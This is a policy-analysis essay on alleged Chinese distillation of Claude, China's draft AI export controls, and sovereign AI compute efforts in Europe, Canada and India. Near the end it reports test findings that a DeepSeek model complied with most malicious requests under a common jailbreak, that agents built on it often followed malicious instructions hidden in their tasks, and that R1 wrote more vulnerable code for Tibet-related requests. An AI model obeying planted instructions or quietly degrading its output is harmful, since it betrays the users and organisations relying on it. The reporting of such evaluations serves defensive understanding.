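Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it secretly with a competitor's model.

Distillation can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Reinforcement learning requires many attempts at hard tasks, and a developer can skip some of them by training on good solutions from a stronger model. This frees up computing power for experiments, and Chinese developers are particularly short of computing power for that purpose.

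In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

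Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese developers and gave much higher numbers. Its counts cover different periods, so the table adds a daily average.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
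| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. However, Anthropic may have picked an unusually busy two weeks for DeepSeek. Anthropic gave no new totals for the other two developers, MiniMax and SenseTime.

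If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 151 billion tokens, or about 1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to replace a model's initial training, but a very large amount for the later stages, when a developer teaches the model to reason, write code and use tools. Anthropic says the Chinese developers wanted these abilities.

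Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If so, some Chinese customers whom Anthropic refuses to serve were unknowingly using Claude and sending an American company confidential data, including internal code from a large Chinese state-owned enterprise.

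OpenAI has made similar accusations but published fewer figures. In February it told House lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, according to Dear Hueman, citing CNN. In September it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic says it identified the companies it accused in February with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and other technical evidence, which other companies confirmed in some cases. It has published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its claims. Anthropic also has an interest in the findings because it competes with these companies and campaigns for stricter chip controls.

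Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) provides some independent support. The review it describes, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. This is good evidence that the practice is widespread in China, though an academic openly describing it in a paper differs from a company using thousands of fake accounts.

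The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the broadest claim in a joint advisory on 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, as CyberScoop quoted them. The published numbers don't establish this. Anthropic's February count of exchanges for DeepSeek was very small, although DeepSeek could also have used other American models. A count of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved a developer's own model.

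ByteDance is a useful comparison because neither the advisory nor Anthropic's report accuses it. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance could probably tolerate slower progress better than smaller developers because it rents so many chips abroad. If its models stay close to its Chinese competitors' in capability, distillation is probably less essential than the agencies say.

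The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called an earlier White House version of them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and its commerce ministry called the September claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

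Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, said American companies were trying to "kick away the ladder" by attacking a method the whole industry uses (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Distillation is common, but that doesn't rebut the allegations about fake accounts. Critics also fairly question Anthropic's consistency, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models (Fortune, 2026).

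Reuters says distillation could undercut chip controls, since Chinese developers can use American models to gain abilities they lack the chips to develop alone. Anthropic argues that the controls remain necessary because large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips, and that Chinese progress makes the controls look less effective than they are. Both effects can be real, but if Anthropic is mostly right, Chinese models should fall further behind as American developers get better at stopping distillation.

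### What Washington and the developers did

In April 2026 White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. The White House planned to share information with US developers and help them coordinate their defences. According to TechRadar, the State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. September's advisory added more names and technical detail for developers to use.

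None of these steps made distillation illegal. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported in June that export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation. Using stolen payment cards is already a crime, and a developer can sue for breach of contract, but criminal charges and lawsuits are of little use against a company in Hangzhou. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) says China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

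In practice, developers have to protect themselves from distillation, which is training another model on their models' answers. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the answers less useful for this purpose. It also blocks requests that look like distillation. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that early results showed distillers getting 90% to 99% less data.

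The defences also affect other customers, some of whom had to change their software. Anthropic says the new filters could wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but for a company that sends a million requests a day, that could still mean hundreds of daily failures. The defences may also have to keep changing. Uren (2026) takes the pessimistic view in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

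### China's limits on foreign and Chinese models

American developers couldn't freely serve the Chinese public even if they wanted to. China's internet filters block ChatGPT, and since August 2023 China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow its content rules and, in many cases, pass a security assessment and register. These rules are looser for companies that use AI only internally, so the American restrictions probably matter most to Chinese businesses and programmers.

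China also plans to control exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data. It would also ban exports of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information systems. Companies would need permission to export technologies in a separate, restricted category.

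The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad, but not giving foreigners access through an API, a website or an app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). For example, Alibaba could run a restricted model in Hangzhou and sell a Brazilian bank access to it without an export licence, but the controls would apply if it put the model on a server in São Paulo.

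This is close to the distinction BIS made for cloud software in 2014. It lets Chinese developers keep selling abroad, where their models have become popular, while giving officials more control over who gets a copy. Beijing had considered going further. In July, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, AsiaOne reported.

The controls would not cover technology that is already public, including published models. The commerce ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own data centres abroad. It said the changes were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software by itself. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the ministry called the revision routine and said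 it wasn't aimed at any country.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day it appeared. If the final version is similar, a Chinese developer that serves users from rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia could face both US and Chinese controls. Its provider would need a US licence to supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power, and the developer might need a Chinese licence to put a restricted model on those chips.

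## Europe, Canada and other countries seek models and computing they control

Governments in Europe, Canada and India want AI that no foreign government can switch off. They are putting billions into local data centres and developers, while American companies offer them "sovereign" versions of American products. Most of the new computing capacity has not been built yet, and nearly all of it will use American chips. But a country can already protect itself against losing access to a particular model by downloading one whose weights are public.

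### Two shocks for US allies

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set caps on chip imports for 17 of the EU's 27 members. BIS never enforced the rule, so it mostly damaged trust. The June 2026 order immediately led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from everyone.

Two days after the order, the European Commission said it was checking the consequences for European users and added that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and said the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

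Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). He also compared relying on a few models to the risks that built up before the 2008 financial crisis (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). Canada had special reason to notice the US restrictions because Anthropic had given its government access to Mythos earlier that month (Rieger and Soltys, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*).

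India's government asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the country's AI self-reliance, according to an Economic Times report cited in Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. President Emmanuel Macron said France and India were exploring closer cooperation on AI (Kapoor, 2026, *National Security vs AI Access*).

However, the main spending programmes predate the suspension. Canada launched its C$2 billion computing strategy in December 2024, before either shock, and India started its national AI programme earlier that year. The EU adopted the legal basis for its largest data centres in January 2026. The Council of the EU justified them by saying that the next generation of frontier models would need machines that large.

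Other disputes with Washington also pushed Europe in this direction. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. European privacy law is another reason, because US law can require American companies to hand over data they store in Europe. The June order gave supporters of these programmes a new argument, but it was not the reason the programmes began.

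### The EU's seven gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". Industry-led groups will build and run them. The EU and national governments will buy computing time in advance, which makes it easier for the builders to borrow, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

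The EU's AI gigafactory plan combines up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion from private investors, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Only about €1 billion had been committed when the call opened (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). Most of the public share is to come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028.

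Some governments had hoped to pay with money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. In March the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) pointed out that governments would have to sign contracts for that money by June and spend it by August. The call opened at the end of July, so they probably could not use it unless the Commission relaxed the rules.

EuroHPC moved the bidding deadline from 12 November to 3 December for one part of the tender and to 4 February 2027 for the other, to give national governments time to approve their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It originally planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. Even without further delays, the sites would start running in the second half of 2028.

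Each gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful of Europe's existing "AI factories", which are public computing centres for researchers and small companies. JUPITER, Europe's largest public supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If EuroHPC uses JUPITER for the comparison, each gigafactory needs at least 72,000 chips, and seven need about 504,000. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the rate for Humain's expansion in Saudi Arabia, those chips would draw about 1.6 gigawatts. Anthropic alone planned to have 5 gigawatts in 2026.

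Even that may cost more than the EU expects. In March 2026 the French developer Mistral borrowed €722 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to Laurent (2026) in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*. That is about €52,000 per chip. At the same price, the minimum for seven gigafactories would cost:

$$504{,}000 \times €52{,}000 \approx €26 \text{ billion}$$

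This would leave about €4 billion of the planned €30 billion for buildings, power and everything else. The estimated chip cost is too high if Mistral's loan also covered other equipment, but the EU may well build fewer than seven sites or need more private money.

The gigafactories will also depend on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the builders, as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. In the August 2025 joint statement on that deal, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The gigafactories therefore help the EU make those purchases as well as reduce its reliance on American clouds.

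A letter of intent would not replace an export licence if the US Bureau of Industry and Security brought back something like the AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen EU members have joined the gigafactory purchase, and the rule would have capped AI chip imports for at least eight of them, including the Czech Republic. A gigafactory in Prague with 72,000 GB300s would have had a total processing performance of 4.3 billion, more than five times the basic allowance for the whole country.

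Europe already has some public computing. EuroHPC has installed 12 supercomputers, including JUPITER, and is setting up 19 AI factories. Outside the EU, Britain opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. These machines are valuable for research but small by the standards of frontier developers.

### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral is the closest thing Europe has to a frontier developer with its own data centres. If the 13,800 chips it financed in March are GB300s, they would need about 43 megawatts of power and could complete a training run at the AI Diffusion Rule's frontier threshold in about three months.

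In August 2026 Mistral announced a much larger plan, for up to 1 gigawatt of European capacity by 2030. It is selling some of that capacity in advance as "European Compute Units", which customers can later exchange for computing time, according to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that almost none of the gigawatt exists yet, and that customers commit for about five years and cannot leave early.

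The first five customers are the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts. Stanciuc points out that ASML led Mistral's funding round in September 2025. As an investor and a state institution, ASML and Caisse des Dépôts have reasons to support Mistral that ordinary customers don't, so their orders are weaker evidence of demand than those of the other three.

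Mistral's largest known computing customer may be an American company, Microsoft. In July Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's European capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Two months later Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The Microsoft deal gives Mistral income to borrow against, but European customers can't rent the same chips directly. The deal also suggests that the general shortage of computing power is helping Mistral at least as much as Europe's wish for independence is.

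In Canada, Cohere sells models that businesses and governments can run on their own computers. Three days after the June order, its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, reported a "huge number of inbounds" (enquiries) from businesses, and many from governments outside the United States and China, according to Riehl's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* (2026). Pineau had a commercial reason to emphasize demand, and there is little public evidence of how many of those who enquired became customers after Fable 5 returned.

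Canada's strategy shows how hard it is to keep foreign companies out of the supply chain. The government funds public supercomputers and supports commercial data centres. In December 2024, in one of the strategy's first awards, it offered Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in Canada. Cohere's partner for the data centre was CoreWeave, an American company.

### India spreads its chips thinly

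The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) and had arranged access to more than 38,000 AI chips by June 2026. By August the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

Those approvals came to about 9.3 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used 2.8 million for the main training of its V3 model, so the whole total would cover about three such runs. If all 38,000 chips worked around the clock, they would supply it in:

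$$\frac{9{,}300{,}000}{38{,}000} \approx 245 \text{ hours, or about 10 days}$$

Either other customers are using most of the chips or the government still has many left to allocate. In both cases, the number of chips alone is a poor measure of how much computing Indian developers get.

The Indian government concentrates some of its help on favoured companies. It planned to take a 1% to 2% stake in the developer Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, according to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. After the June order, participants in the Indian debate proposed a fund of $5 billion a year and wider use of open models (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). Each year's funding would be several times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget.

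In July, India's cabinet approved a chip manufacturing programme of 1.27 trillion rupees, about twelve times the AI budget. The government's stated aims were economic growth, secure supply chains and technological leadership, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). These are mainly industrial policy goals, which India would probably have pursued without the US controls. The new factories are unlikely to make substitutes for Nvidia's best chips soon, because those chips need some of the world's most advanced manufacturing.

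### American "sovereign" offers

American companies noticed the demand early. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to expand its European data-centre capacity by 40% over two years. It also promised to challenge in court any government order to stop its cloud services in Europe, and to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if the challenge failed.

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries the next month. Under the programme, OpenAI offers to help governments build local data centres and adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, and asks them to invest in its American data centres in return. The Abu Dhabi campus was the programme's first project. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a version for Germany's public sector, to start in 2026. SAP's subsidiary Delos would run it in Germany on Microsoft's cloud technology,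 and SAP planned to expand Delos's computing capacity to 4,000 AI chips.

These offers help with privacy rules and ordinary failures, but they would have done little in June 2026. Anthropic withdrew its models the same evening, before Microsoft's lawyers could have helped. The order was also addressed to Anthropic, so it isn't clear that Microsoft's promise would have applied. The Swiss backup could keep email and databases running, but Microsoft did not promise to leave copies of OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights with its European partners.

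Local data centres don't fully solve the privacy problem either. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but that this had never happened.

Storing OpenAI's model weights in a German data centre even gives the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a stronger legal basis for intervening, because sending the weights there is clearly an export, while serving German users from a data centre in Ohio may not be.

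### Who can cut off what

The table compares the main options for a European customer.

| Option | Who owns the site? | Who makes the chips? | Whose law reaches the operator? | Who can withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude or GPT on Microsoft's European cloud | Microsoft or its landlord | Mostly Nvidia | EU and US | The developer, Microsoft or the US government |
| OpenAI's service for Germany | SAP or its landlord | Probably Nvidia | EU; US law reaches OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI or the US government |
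| Mistral's own service | Mistral or its partners | Nvidia | EU | Mistral |
| EU gigafactory | Winning consortium | Probably Nvidia, AMD or Qualcomm | EU, and US if an American company runs it | Depends on the model |
| Downloaded open-weight model | The customer | Usually Nvidia | Customer's own country | Nobody |

All five options depend on American chips, and the EAR still apply to those chips after they reach Europe. But losing access to new chips does harm much more slowly than losing access to a model. Fable 5's customers did not have years to adjust when they lost access to it. If BIS stopped all shipments to France tomorrow, Mistral's 13,800 chips would keep working, and the company would fall behind over the next few years as its competitors bought better ones.

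Buying from Mistral removes the US government's most direct way to withdraw a model. Mistral lets customers choose to have their requests processed in Europe, but still allows limited transfers to subcontractors elsewhere. Its customers also lose access to the strongest models unless they keep an American supplier.

### Open-weight models as insurance

A country can keep a downloaded model as insurance against withdrawal without building a gigafactory. A standard server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 671 gigabytes of weights in DeepSeek's V3, and can handle a moderate number of users. It costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which a ministry could afford, although the ministry would also need engineers to keep the system running.

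Many organisations already run AI models themselves. Mistral says most of its customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models made up about 17% of recent downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, slightly more than American models did. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one engineer may download a model many times and another may download it and never use it.

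Countries sometimes choose non-American models for reasons other than protecting themselves against US policy. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for a new version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages. It had previously used models from Meta and Google. Qwen's strength in the region's languages is enough to explain the choice.

In August 2026 Mistral began offering GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing developer Z.ai, and said it would run under the same regional controls as Mistral's own models. BIS had put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, which limits what companies may send to Z.ai but doesn't stop a French company from using weights that Z.ai has published.

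Chinese hardware carries more political risk than Chinese models. In May 2025, a week after BIS's warning about Huawei chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with Huawei chips and a DeepSeek model. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips. Malaysia hopes to attract data centres with Nvidia chips, so cooperating with Washington mattered more to it than a few thousand Huawei chips.

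The security objections to Chinese models are partly about where the models run. Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over how the company handled users' data, but a copy of the model running on a server in Milan need not send any data to China.

Other problems come with the weights. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, reported in September 2025 that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common bypass, compared with 8% for American models. Software agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The department has an interest in these results because it wants foreign customers to buy American AI, but the differences are too large to dismiss for that reason. A company that lets such a model handle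 its email needs to add its own safeguards.

Political training may also affect work that seems unrelated to politics. The security company CrowdStrike found in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time, but 27% when the request said the software was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental result of training than deliberate sabotage. Customers can test for a pattern they suspect, but they can't rule out every hidden behaviour by inspecting the model's 671 billion parameters.

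Quality is less of an objection to Chinese models than it used to be. They have trailed American models by about seven months on average, which matters a lot for finding software vulnerabilities but much less for summarising documents. Access to new models may be a bigger problem, because the Chinese government has considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones. If it did, existing copies would keep working but slowly become outdated.

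For most customers, an open model is therefore best used as a backup. A Canadian hospital, for example, could use Claude for its daily work and keep a downloaded model on its own server, with both connected to the same software. A hospital that had tested this backup beforehand could have switched to it on the evening of 12 June, before its night shift began.
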